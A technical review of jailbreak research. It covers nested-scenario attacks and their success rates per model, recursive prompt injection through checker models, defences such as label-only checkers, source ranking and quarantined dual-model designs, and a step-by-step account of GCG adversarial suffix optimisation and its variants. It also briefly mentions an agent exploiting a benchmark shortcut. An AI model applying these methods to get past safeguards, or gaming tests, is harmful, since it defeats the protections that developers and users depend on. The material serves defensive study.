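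More recent tests show that ReNeLLM's effect varies by model. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran ReNeLLM on 100 harmful requests, with up to 80 attempts at each. For comparison, they also sent the plain requests the same number of times. With GPT-4o, ReNeLLM succeeded on 87% of requests, compared with 11% for plain requests. With Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 12% and 9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

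Fixed personas, an older kind of fiction in which the attacker tells the model to play a character with no rules, now work less often than plain requests. Three well-known personas had a success rate of zero with GPT-4o and at most 1% with Claude Sonnet 4, while plain requests succeeded 7% and 5% of the time, respectively. Luo and Han suggest that developers have trained their models against these characters.

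Other nested attacks did work on Claude Sonnet 4. One that disguises a request as a program to complete succeeded on 24% of requests, and SeqBreak, which uses a different structured format, succeeded on 60%. Asking plainly, with the same limit of 36 attempts, succeeded on 6%. These results fit the explanation based on unfamiliar formats, since the model resists formats that its developer has probably seen but remains vulnerable to some that resemble them. Luo and Han switched off the models' reasoning for these tests, so the rates may differ in normal use.

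Peng and colleagues' results for DeepInception show how much depends on the developer. The ranges in the table cover two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Original DeepInception | With settings invented by a language model | With settings based on the target's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0–0.5% | 7.3–12.0% | 6.5–8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3–50.0% | 81.2–86.7% | 84.5–88.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.7–94.5% | 91.7–93.8% | 92.5–95.2% |

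Ministral-3-8B is newer than Llama-3.1-8B but much less resistant. Qwen3.5-9B resists the original attack almost completely and the adapted versions fairly well. Activating any single feature lowered Qwen3.5-9B's refusal score by about 2% at most, compared with up to 30% for the other two models.

Adding a scenario can make an attack less effective. Peng and colleagues added scenarios to PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request in response to another model's refusals. PAIR alone succeeded on 21.5% of requests with GPT-5. Scenarios invented by a language model reduced this to 15.0%, and those discovered in Qwen3.5-9B to 10.0%, but those discovered in Ministral-3-8B raised it to 49.0%. An attacker who doesn't know which formats a model handles badly may gain nothing from nesting.

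Attackers can also have a model write a new story for every request. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) trained a small model to do this and reports success rates of 81.0% against GPT-OSS, 66.5% against GPT-4 and 33.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 200 requests with one attempt at each. The decline of the famous prompts from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about how well stories work in general.

Developers can't solve the problem by making models refuse fiction, since people often ask for crime novels and half-finished programs. Li and colleagues tested a defence that puts an example of a refusal in the prompt. It reduced DeepInception's score to 20.0% with GPT-4o, apparently the minimum, but it also made models decline ordinary requests for stories. An output classifier can allow a story while blocking a working recipe inside it, but only if it detects the recipe. When Li and colleagues ran Llama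 Guard on GPT-4's replies, it classified 96.9% as safe, so either Llama Guard missed many harmful replies or the judge had labelled too many replies harmful.

### Instructions that pass from one model to another

Many developers have a second model check the first model's replies. Schulhoff and colleagues, who ran the HackAPrompt competition, point out that a user can get the first model to include an instruction in its reply, and the second model may follow that instruction instead of doing the check. They call this recursive prompt hacking, also known as recursive prompt injection.

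Suppose the parents in the marzipan example add a checking model, which reads every reply from the baking assistant and decides whether to show it to the child. The attack then runs like this:

**child's message → baking assistant → reply containing an instruction → checking model → reply approved**

The flaw is in the next-to-last step, where the checking model receives the parents' instructions and the assistant's reply in one sequence of tokens and can mistake one for the other. The child never writes to the checking model directly but can influence the reply, so a reply from the parents' own assistant is no more trustworthy than the message that prompted it.

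Schulhoff and colleagues give an example of the attack in which a checking model repeats a phrase instead of answering a yes-or-no question. They don't give a separate success rate, so the example shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The same flaw can appear wherever one model takes another's output as input. For instance, an agent may act on a second model's summary of a web page, and an instruction on the page can survive in the summary. Judge models in jailbreak experiments are also at risk, because the attacker has helped to shape the replies they evaluate.

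### Checkers that return only a label

Schulhoff and colleagues recommend returning only a label where an application doesn't need free text. If software accepts only "allow" or "block" from the checking model and treats any other output as "block", a checker that starts repeating phrases will block the reply. The checker also can't pass an attacker's text on to a user or another model.

This has few drawbacks, although the developer loses the checker's explanation of its decision, which would help when a user complains about a mistake. The main problem remains, because restricting the output limits what a compromised checker can do but doesn't make it harder to compromise. The attacker in the marzipan example, a child, only wants the checker to choose "allow", and a label-only format permits that answer.

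A developer could instead use a checker that doesn't follow instructions. Schulhoff and colleagues suggest simple statistical methods based on how often certain words occur. Such a program has no instructions to override, but it understands very little, so an attacker can get past it by rewording the text. Models acquire much of their ability to understand disguised requests together with the ability to follow instructions, so it is hard to get one without the other. Anthropic's linear probe is a compromise, because it draws on the main model's activations but follows no instructions itself. An attacker can still look for text that changes the activations in their favour, but can't tell the probe what to answer.

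### Ranking instructions by source

A developer can also train a model to give some sources more authority than others. Typically, the developer's instructions rank first, the user's rank second, and instructions in text from documents, tools or other models have no authority. The developer trains the model on examples where these sources conflict and rewards it for obeying the higher-ranked one. In the marzipan example, the checking model would learn to treat everything in the assistant's reply as material to examine, including any sentence addressed to the checker.

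Training a model to ignore instructions in documents works with ordinary applications and requires no new software, but the developer has to pay for the training and risks making the model less useful. For example, a user might give an assistant a recipe and ask it to prepare a shopping list by following the instructions on page two. A model that had learned to ignore all instructions in documents would fail at this task, so it has to work out which ones the user has endorsed, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

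The ranking also works only as well as the model can tell sources apart, and the findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gain authority by imitating a trusted source's style. Schulhoff and colleagues suggest changing the architecture so that a user's text has its own internal representation. This might make the source harder to fake, but developers would have to change how they build and train models.

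Some recent models resist injected instructions much better than older ones. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes a test of injections in synthetic documents that models used to produce compliance records. On average, the attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% with GPT-4o, and between 83.8% and 89.7% with three small open-weight models. These models differ in age, size and much else, so the test can't show how much of the difference comes from training them to rank sources.

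Success rates also varied widely by kind of attack. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's task never succeeded, attempts to extract data succeeded 2% of the time, and two other kinds of attack succeeded 1% and 5% of the time. If all five kinds counted equally, the 10.7% average implies a rate of about 45% for the fifth, falsifying information. Falsification succeeded every time with GPT-4o. A model that is good at ignoring a document's commands may still treat its false claims as true, and ranking instructions does not protect against false claims.

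Ranking instructions by source helps even less against scenario nesting, because the request for a story comes from a user, who is entitled to ask for one. The model recognises the source correctly but still has to decide whether to grant the request.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

The strictest approach is to keep untrusted text away from any model that can act. Schulhoff and colleagues cite a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, such as email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them without showing the untrusted text to the privileged model.

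Suppose a father asks his assistant to summarise a recipe from a website and email the summary to a cousin. The privileged model plans to fetch the page, have the quarantined model summarise it, store the result as SUMMARY and send SUMMARY to the cousin. It sees only the name SUMMARY, never the text. If the web page contains an instruction to send the father's address book to a stranger, the quarantined model might try to follow it, but it has no access to the address book and no way to send email. The worst it can do is write a bad summary, which the software will send to the cousin.

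According to Schulhoff and colleagues, this design can make prompt injection impossible "in a limited context". The design has substantial limits. The privileged model can't adapt its plan to what the page contains, so it couldn't handle a request to read a message and do whatever seems appropriate. The developer also has to write software to manage the stored text, and pays to run two models for tasks that one could have done. The summary can still be false, so the cousin may still get a recipe with salt in place of sugar.

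Developers will be tempted to relax the separation for more flexibility, but letting the privileged model read SUMMARY allows recursive prompt injection, in which an instruction passes through one model's output to another model. A safer compromise is to let the quarantined model return only one of a few fixed labels. If the labels are invitation, bill, recipe and other, an attacker can at most choose which of four planned actions the assistant takes. The developer can then check that none of the four would do serious harm, even if applied to the wrong message.

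This approach suits injections because the attacker's text usually comes from a source the developer can identify, such as a website or another model's output. It has no equivalent for scenario nesting, because the model has to read the user's request to answer it.

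## How greedy coordinate gradient finds an adversarial suffix

An adversarial suffix is a usually unreadable string that an attacker adds to the end of a request, leaving the request itself in plain words. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for finding one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which needs white-box access.

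### Making agreement the most likely opening

GCG starts with the words that the attacker wants at the beginning of the reply and searches for a suffix that makes them more probable. Suppose the child in the marzipan example has a copy of the model behind the family's baking assistant. The target could be "Sure, here is how to make marzipan". The search tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

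where x is the whole input and y is the target. The input includes the system text, the markers of the chat template and the child's request, but the search changes only the suffix. Each position in the suffix can hold any of the V tokens in the model's vocabulary. If the target consists of h tokens, y₁ to yₕ, its probability is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₕ | x, y₁, …, yₕ₋₁)

In an invented example, a target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.04, so the loss is 3.2. A suffix that raised the first probability to 0.6 would increase the product to 0.24 and lower the loss to 1.4. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin its reply with the target.

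Zou and colleagues target only the opening of a harmful answer and rely on the model to continue from there. They considered targeting a complete answer but decided against it for two reasons. A model can answer a question in many ways, and its own wording may be far more probable than any text the attacker chooses. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work on many.

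Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt exploited this effect in *Jailbroken* by telling models to begin with an agreeable phrase. According to Zou and colleagues, such instructions have only marginal success, and slightly better safety training can often stop them. GCG instead searches for tokens that make the model likely to produce the opening, whether or not those tokens mean anything to a person.

The target can also be too short. If it were only "Sure", a suffix could reach a low loss with an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke. Zou and colleagues prevent this by restating the request in the target.

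Even with a good target, the loss measures only how the reply begins. A model can agree to help and then refuse or write something useless. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judging replies by their opening words greatly overestimates GCG's success, compared with having GPT-4o judge their meaning. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an alternative objective that adapts to the model and depends on what its replies mean.

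### Why ordinary gradient descent does not work

Developers train language models by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. An attacker can't make such small changes to a suffix, because they can replace "plum" with "kite" but there is no token a hundredth of the way between them.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker could adjust those numbers gradually. But the result would almost never match a real token, so the attacker would have to convert it to real tokens before anyone could type it. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that this conversion loses precision gained during the optimisation.

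An attacker also cannot try every suffix. Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes on models with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which gives 32,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes.

### One step of the search

GCG changes one token at a time and uses gradients to decide which changes are worth testing. To calculate these gradients, it represents each token in the suffix as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. The model can process only whole tokens, but mathematically the loss still has a slope with respect to each entry. If g(i, v) is the slope for token v at position i, then replacing the current token a with v should change the loss by about

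ΔL ≈ g(i, v) − g(i, a)

Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives this estimate for every token at every position. Each step of the search then goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradients for all positions in the suffix.
2. At each position, make a shortlist of the k tokens with the most negative gradients.
3. Make B copies of the suffix. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
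4. Run the model on all the copies, calculate the exact loss for each, and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The method is greedy because it always takes the best of the changes it has just tested. "Coordinate" means it changes one position at a time. The last step compares the new suffixes only with one another, so the loss can rise if none of them improves on the old suffix.

With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps at each step. Zou and colleagues set k to 256, which leaves 5,120 swaps on the shortlists, and B to 512, so they tested fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps. Over 500 steps, they made 256,000 evaluations, compared with 320 million if they had tested every swap.

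The search works on tokens, but an attacker sends text, which the target's tokenizer may divide differently. A suffix containing "mar" followed by "zipan" might come back as "marzi" and "pan", which could have a completely different effect. As *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes, GCG converts each candidate to text and back to tokens, and discards those that change unless all of them do.

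### A worked example

A small case shows why GCG checks the gradient's suggestions. Suppose the suffix has two positions, the vocabulary contains only "plum", "kite" and "lamp", and the target is the sentence about marzipan. All the numbers are invented. A real model represents each token with thousands of numbers, but here one is enough: 0 for plum, 1 for kite and 2 for lamp. If a is the number for the first token and b the number for the second, let the loss be

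L = 4 + (0.3a + b − 1)²

The search begins with "plum plum", so a and b are both 0 and the loss is 5. The slope of the loss there is −0.6 for a and −2 for b. Multiplying each slope by the three tokens' numbers gives the one-hot gradients, which are 0, −0.6 and −1.2 for the first position and 0, −2 and −4 for the second. The table compares the losses these gradients predict with the exact losses.

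| New suffix | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| kite plum | 4.4 | 4.49 |
| lamp plum | 3.8 | 4.16 |
| plum kite | 3.0 | 4.00 |
| plum lamp | 1.0 | 5.00 |

The gradient ranks "plum lamp" first, but it is the worst of the four and leaves the loss unchanged. Moving from plum to lamp, the loss falls until kite and then rises back to its starting value. The prediction is wrong because it is based on the loss falling at a constant rate all the way to lamp.

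GCG evaluates the suffixes exactly and chooses "plum kite", which raises the probability of the target from 0.7% to 1.8%. The result also depends on the length of the shortlists. With only one token per position, both shortlists would contain only "lamp", and the best available suffix would be "lamp plum".

The same kind of error occurs with real models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) explains that GCG's ranking does not separate the direction of a swap from its size, so a distant token can rank highly even if it lies partly in the wrong direction. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of 64 shortlisted tokens with their ranking by exact loss, at ten points in a search. Agreement was 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, and penalising distant tokens raised it to 0.285.

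The gradient may still be useful for choosing the shortlist, since it had already selected all 64 tokens. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses a similar search to find text that activates particular features inside a model, provides some evidence for this. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient ranked highly were more likely to reduce the loss. But the gradient undervalued some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, so a shortlist will tend to leave them out.

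### From HotFlip and AutoPrompt to GCG

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the components of their attack already existed in similar forms. The use of one-hot gradients goes back at least to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used them to fool a program that sorted news stories by topic. In one example, the program classified a story as world news with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a P made the program classify the story as science and technology with 95% confidence.

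HotFlip uses one forward and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every possible letter change, then adds up these estimates to find several changes that work well together. This is much faster than calculating the exact loss for every change, but HotFlip doesn't correct wrong estimates. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the classifier on altered stories, the attack's success rate fell from 98.2% to 69.3%.

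Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed *AutoPrompt* for a harmless purpose, which was to find out what language models had learned in pretraining without training them any further. Building on work by Wallace and colleagues, they added the same few "trigger" tokens to every input and searched for tokens that made the right answers more probable. With the resulting prompt, the model RoBERTa correctly classified 91.4% of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The best triggers were already unreadable, and one contained "atmosphere", "dialogue" and "Clone" in an order that made no sense.

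AutoPrompt also added the exact check that HotFlip lacks. It shortlists replacements for one position, runs the model with each of them and keeps the best. GCG's main change is to test swaps from all positions together and pick the one with the lowest exact loss, rather than choosing the position in advance. In the worked example, an AutoPrompt search that had chosen the first position could do no better than "lamp plum", with a loss of 4.16, while GCG would find "plum kite". Both methods need the same number of evaluations per step, so the improvement adds almost no computation.

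### Results on the models of 2023

To test GCG, Zou and colleagues created AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and for each one the researchers searched for a prompt that would make the model print it exactly. In this test, the user's message contained only the tokens found by the search, with no request. For the requests, they added a suffix and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. The table gives success rates for the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests, with a separate search for each string or request.

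| Model | Task | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Exact string | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna-7B | Request | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact string | 3% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Request | 45% | 56% |

The paper also gives Llama's result on exact strings as 55% in one place. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous values and convert them to tokens, never got either model to output an exact string.

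The exact strings are the more convincing test because nobody has to judge whether the reply is harmful. Testing all positions together also made the most difference there. On ordinary requests, AutoPrompt was nearly as good as GCG against Vicuna, which had weak safety training, and not far behind against Llama. A weaker search is apparently enough to make the model start agreeing, but forcing a particular 16-token sentence requires a good one.

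Later researchers have found different success rates for GCG on the same Llama model. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports 40% on 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) reports 66.0% on 200. Wang and Qi tested half as many suffixes per step as Zou and colleagues but allowed twice as many steps, so the maximum number of evaluations was the same. The differences probably come from the choice of requests, the judges and chance.

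The models in these tests are small, and most are now several years old. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* tested open models of several sizes and found that GCG succeeded less often on larger ones, which it attributes to their more complicated loss. In principle, an attacker with the weights of a large model could compensate by searching for longer, but each evaluation of a larger model also takes more compute. The paper also found that requests involving code were considerably more vulnerable than standard harmful requests.

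### One suffix for many requests

A universal suffix is one that works on many different requests. It can save an attacker a great deal of work, because a single search produces something that anyone can paste after a new request. To find one, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests:

L₁(x₁s) + L₂(x₂s) + … + Lₘ(xₘs)

Here s is the shared suffix, xⱼs is request j followed by that suffix, and Lⱼ is the loss for request j, which has its own target opening. The search adds up the gradients in the same way to make its shortlists, after scaling them so that a request with very steep gradients doesn't dominate the sum.

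The search begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using all the requests from the start. The early steps also take less computation, because each step requires 512 evaluations with one request and 12,800 with 25.

Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. On Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on all of the original requests and 98% of the new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 88% and 84%. The small difference between old and new requests suggests that the suffixes had a general effect on refusals. AutoPrompt did equally well on new requests with Vicuna but reached only 35% with Llama. Zou and colleagues also optimised suffixes on the combined loss from several models, and some of these suffixes worked on commercial models whose weights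 they didn't have.

Oddly, the shared suffix succeeded 84% of the time on Llama, while suffixes optimised for one request at a time succeeded only 56% of the time. This may be because a search with a single request can reach a low loss by making that one opening likely without much affecting the rest of the reply, whereas a suffix that has to work on 25 requests can't rely on the details of any of them. Luck may also have played a part, since the 56% comes from 100 separate searches but the 84% comes from a single suffix, and another search might have found a worse one.

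Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a lower success rate in *Breadth Beats Depth*. They optimised suffixes on 20 requests and tried them on 200 from HarmBench, a different benchmark. Plain GCG succeeded on 43.7% of these with Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs. They also tested only 128 candidate suffixes per step, a quarter as many as Zou and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

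Xiao and colleagues argue that an average loss is a poor guide to how many requests a suffix will work on. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the loss for a request falls below 2, and consider two suffixes with these invented losses:

| Suffix | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Average loss | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Second | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3 |

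GCG would select the first suffix because its average loss is lower, although the second works on more requests. The search can also keep reducing the losses for requests 1 and 2 long after both have succeeded, without ever reducing the loss for request 3 by much.

Their method, BOSS, therefore also counts the requests with a loss below a threshold and measures the loss on the hardest ones. GCG follows a single path, and the suffix that looks best now may not lead to the best one later, so BOSS divides the same 500 steps among several short searches and continues only the most promising. BOSS raised GCG's success rate on Llama from 43.7% to 78.7%. Using the new criteria only to decide which searches to continue gave 55.0%, and using them only to choose the final suffix gave 65.2%, so much of the benefit came from choosing better among suffixes the searches had already found.

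Wang and Qi changed the loss differently, and a suffix optimised on one request with their method can work on others. Plain GCG weights every target token equally, while their method gives more weight to the tokens that the model finds least probable. These tend to concern an answer's format, such as the start of a numbered list, rather than its subject. Many answers share a format, so a suffix that produces it for one request often does so for others. Four suffixes that Wang and Qi selected as examples, each optimised on one request, worked on 76% to 96% of other requests.

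With a separate search for each request, Wang and Qi's method raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from GCG's 66.0% to 99.5% and cut the average search from 534 steps to 41. They also used a different kind of target reply and added a loss term that makes refusals less probable, so the new weights may not account for the whole improvement.

### Speed, readability and position

Several researchers have tried to make GCG faster. In the original version, every position is equally likely to change. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) tracked a search for 1,000 steps and found that the selected swap usually replaced a token with a positive gradient, which was probably increasing the loss. Restricting the search to those positions avoids many unproductive tests.

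Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, avoid running the model backwards by training a simple formula to predict the gradient from the forward run's activations. For a simpler attack that alters embeddings in a single step, this increased successful attacks per second by 532%, although a smaller share of the attacks succeeded. GCG stands to gain much less, because a predicted gradient would replace only one backward run per step, and GCG would still need hundreds of forward runs to test the candidates.

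Other researchers try to make the added text readable, because perplexity filters, which look for improbable text, can easily catch gibberish. Turbal and colleagues replace GCG's gradients with a diffusion language model, which proposes words to fill a gap based on the text on both sides of it. The search then tests these words against the target model, as GCG does. The loss also penalises improbable wording. The attacker needs the target's token probabilities but not its weights. Turbal and colleagues report that their attack succeeded more often than the others they tried and that filters detected its prompts less often.

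A common weakness of readable attacks is that rewriting the whole request can make it so mild that the model's answer no longer helps the attacker. The researchers try to prevent this by telling the diffusion model what the prompt should ask for and by keeping an exact target for the reply.

The tokens can go before or after the request. Eddoubi and colleagues ran GCG on five open models with each placement.

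| Model | Tokens after the request | Tokens before the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 71% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 83% |

Neither position is always better, so a developer who tests a model only with suffixes could underestimate the risk. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string in both positions, counting the attack as successful if either worked. On Vicuna, this raised the success rate of tokens optimised for the beginning from 83% to 99%. Some of that increase may come from having a second attempt.

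### Comparing the variants

More than 30 descendants of GCG and related methods now exist, and the newer ones do not always outperform the original. Xiao and colleagues found that I-GCG, which its developers presented as an improvement, succeeded on 29.8% of requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 43.7% for the original.

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 methods, using the same amount of computation and a fixed suffix length for each. In one test, each method had to make a model print ten tokens chosen at random. Neither wording nor choice of target can help, so the test measures only how well a method searches. The strongest published method had an average loss of 4.02 on new targets with Qwen2.5-7B. Tuning its settings automatically reduced the loss to 2.45.

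The researchers then had AI agents write new versions of the algorithms, test them and try again. The best version from Claude Opus 4.6 had a loss of 0.26, and the best from Kimi K2.6 had a loss of 0.24. The agents' methods also outperformed published ones in attacks on models trained for safety or to resist prompt injection.

Most of this progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare and mainly concerned ways to escape when a search got stuck. The agents also relied heavily on earlier research. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG instead of the full collection, its lowest loss on its practice targets was 2.12 instead of 0.12. GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target and could contain it from the start. The researchers excluded the version that used this shortcut because it exploited the test without improving the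 search.

These results make it hard to credit a new variant's success to the idea behind it. If tuning alone can reduce the loss so much, a carefully tuned new method may beat an older one with its original settings even if the new idea contributes nothing. *Claudini* therefore recommends comparing new attacks with tuned versions of old ones.

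## Why suffixes work, and when they transfer to other models

Researchers have three main explanations for why adversarial suffixes work. Safety training may act mainly on the first words of a reply, so that a suffix only has to change those. Suffixes may also weaken an internal signal that leads to refusals, or draw the model's attention away from the harmful request. All three explanations could be true, because they describe different parts of the same computation.

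The explanations also matter for transfer, which can mean two things. A suffix transfers between requests if it works on the same model with requests the attacker didn't use to find it. It transfers between models if it works on a model the attacker didn't use to find it. A suffix could work on every request to one model and still fail completely on another.

### The first words of a reply

GCG searches only for an agreeable opening, which would be enough if safety training mostly taught a model to begin with a refusal.

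Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, tested this by forcing open models to begin with "Sure, here is". They left the request unchanged and raised the chosen tokens' scores until the model was almost certain to pick them. They also replaced common refusal words later in the reply with their opposites, such as "sorry" with "glad". The table compares this method with asking the model for the same opening and with using a GCG suffix. A separate language model judged which replies were harmful.

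| Model | Asked for the opening | GCG suffix | Forced opening, with refusal words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 87.3% | 76.9% | 91.2% |
| ChatGLM | 54.2% | 21.0% | 86.5% |
| Marcoroni | 64.0% | 49.6% | 88.7% |
| Llama-2-LoRA | 23.7% | 40.6% | 68.7% |

This test is causal because the researchers changed the reply directly and kept the request the same. But they changed two things at once, so the table can't show how much the opening contributed by itself.

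The comparison of different openings is more informative. Shortening the forced opening to "Sure" reduced the success rate from 86.5% to 56.0% on ChatGLM and from 68.7% to 33.3% on Llama-2-LoRA, but only from 91.2% to 85.4% on Vicuna. The opening clearly affects what follows, but on some models a single agreeable word works much less often than a longer opening.

The first word also seems to be the hardest part of GCG's search. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss for the first, second, fourth and eighth tokens of the target and concluded that the first was limiting the search. They therefore optimised the suffix for the first token alone, then for the full target. With the same total of 500 steps, the success rate on new requests to Llama-2-7B rose from 19.5% to 39.0%. This fits the idea that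 whether a model refuses is determined very early in its reply, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers changed the search, not the model.

In *AttnGCG*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on seven open models and measured how often the models agreed to a request but then failed to fulfil it. On average, 74.1% of the replies had no standard refusal phrase near the beginning, but GPT-4 judged only 64.3% to be successful attacks. The gap averaged 23.5 percentage points on Google's two Gemma models. The researchers attribute the difference to incomplete answers and to refusals later in the reply. If late refusals explain even part of it, safety training has some effect beyond the first few words.

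### The refusal direction

The strongest causal evidence about refusals comes from experiments that Arditi and co-authors published in 2024. As Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, explain, Arditi's team subtracted a model's average activations for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones, much as Husieva and Alvarez later did with conversations. The result is the refusal direction, r. Let h be the list of activations at one token in one layer of the model. If r̂ is the same direction scaled to a length of 1, then h·r̂ measures how strongly the direction is present, and this formula removes it:

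h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

In an invented example with only two activations, h is (5, 5) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The direction's strength in h is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7 times r̂ from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the direction's strength is zero.

When Arditi's team removed the direction at every layer, the open chat models they tested largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga. Because the team changed the activations directly and in both ways, these results are good evidence that the direction affects refusals, but they don't show whether suffixes work by weakening it.

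Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for such a link. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not meant for, or 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination, they calculated how far the suffix moved the activations away from refusal, which they call the suffix push:

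push = h₀·r − h₁·r

Here h₀ is the list of activations at the end of the request without the suffix, and h₁ is the list with it.

A larger push went with a higher chance of success on all four models. When the other measures were at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. For a suffix with a 10% chance of working, that increase would raise the chance to 70% on the Qwen model and 25% on the Llama model.

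On three of the models, requests that were initially more aligned with the refusal direction were harder to attack, and on Vicuna this alignment mattered more than the suffix's push away from refusal. Suffixes also moved the activations in ways unrelated to refusal. When all the measures were considered together, this movement had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two.

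The suffix was the only change to the input, so it caused the push. But the push is only correlated with success, and something else about the suffix could cause both. Ball and colleagues tried to test this by rewarding GCG for finding suffixes with a larger push. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% with the best of six settings, but fell to 0.93% with a stronger reward. The improvement was small, and the new suffixes differed in much more than their push.

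They also had Vicuna rewrite each request ten times. Versions more closely aligned with the refusal direction were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama. Again, rewriting a request also changes other things, so neither experiment isolates the direction as Arditi's did.

Cakar and colleagues searched for suffixes that weakened the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B, either at one token in one layer or everywhere, instead of using GCG's usual target. They compared these suffixes with an ordinary GCG suffix and with removing the direction inside the model. The table shows the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase and the share that each of two automated judges rated harmful.

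| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to Llama Guard | Harmful according to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix that weakens the direction at one point | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix that weakens the direction everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The suffixes usually got rid of the refusal phrases but rarely produced a harmful answer. Removing the direction worked far better, so the suffixes may have weakened it too little, or their tokens may have made the answers worse. The first column is also a very loose measure, because it counts 39% of plain requests as successes although neither judge found a harmful reply among them.

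These results do not rule out the refusal direction as an explanation for successful suffixes, because ordinary GCG also failed. The experiment ran each search for only 200 steps and tested one suffix per method. A better test would be to start with a suffix that works, restore the refusal direction to its original strength inside the model, and check whether the model refuses again.

### Attention drawn away from the request

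When a language model calculates its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much information it takes from that token. Wang and colleagues measured how much attention the suffix received while the model produced GCG's target opening:

s = average of W(i, j) over all target tokens i and suffix tokens j

Here W(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j in the model's last layer. The researchers calculated the same average for the request and for the developer's system text.

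As GCG searched for suffixes on Llama-2-7B, attention to the suffix rose along with the success rate. Attention to the request and the system text generally fell, especially in the first 50 steps. The researchers suggest that the suffix distracts the model from both the harmful request and the developer's safety instructions. This evidence is only correlational. Many things change during a search, and any that rise steadily will correlate with success.

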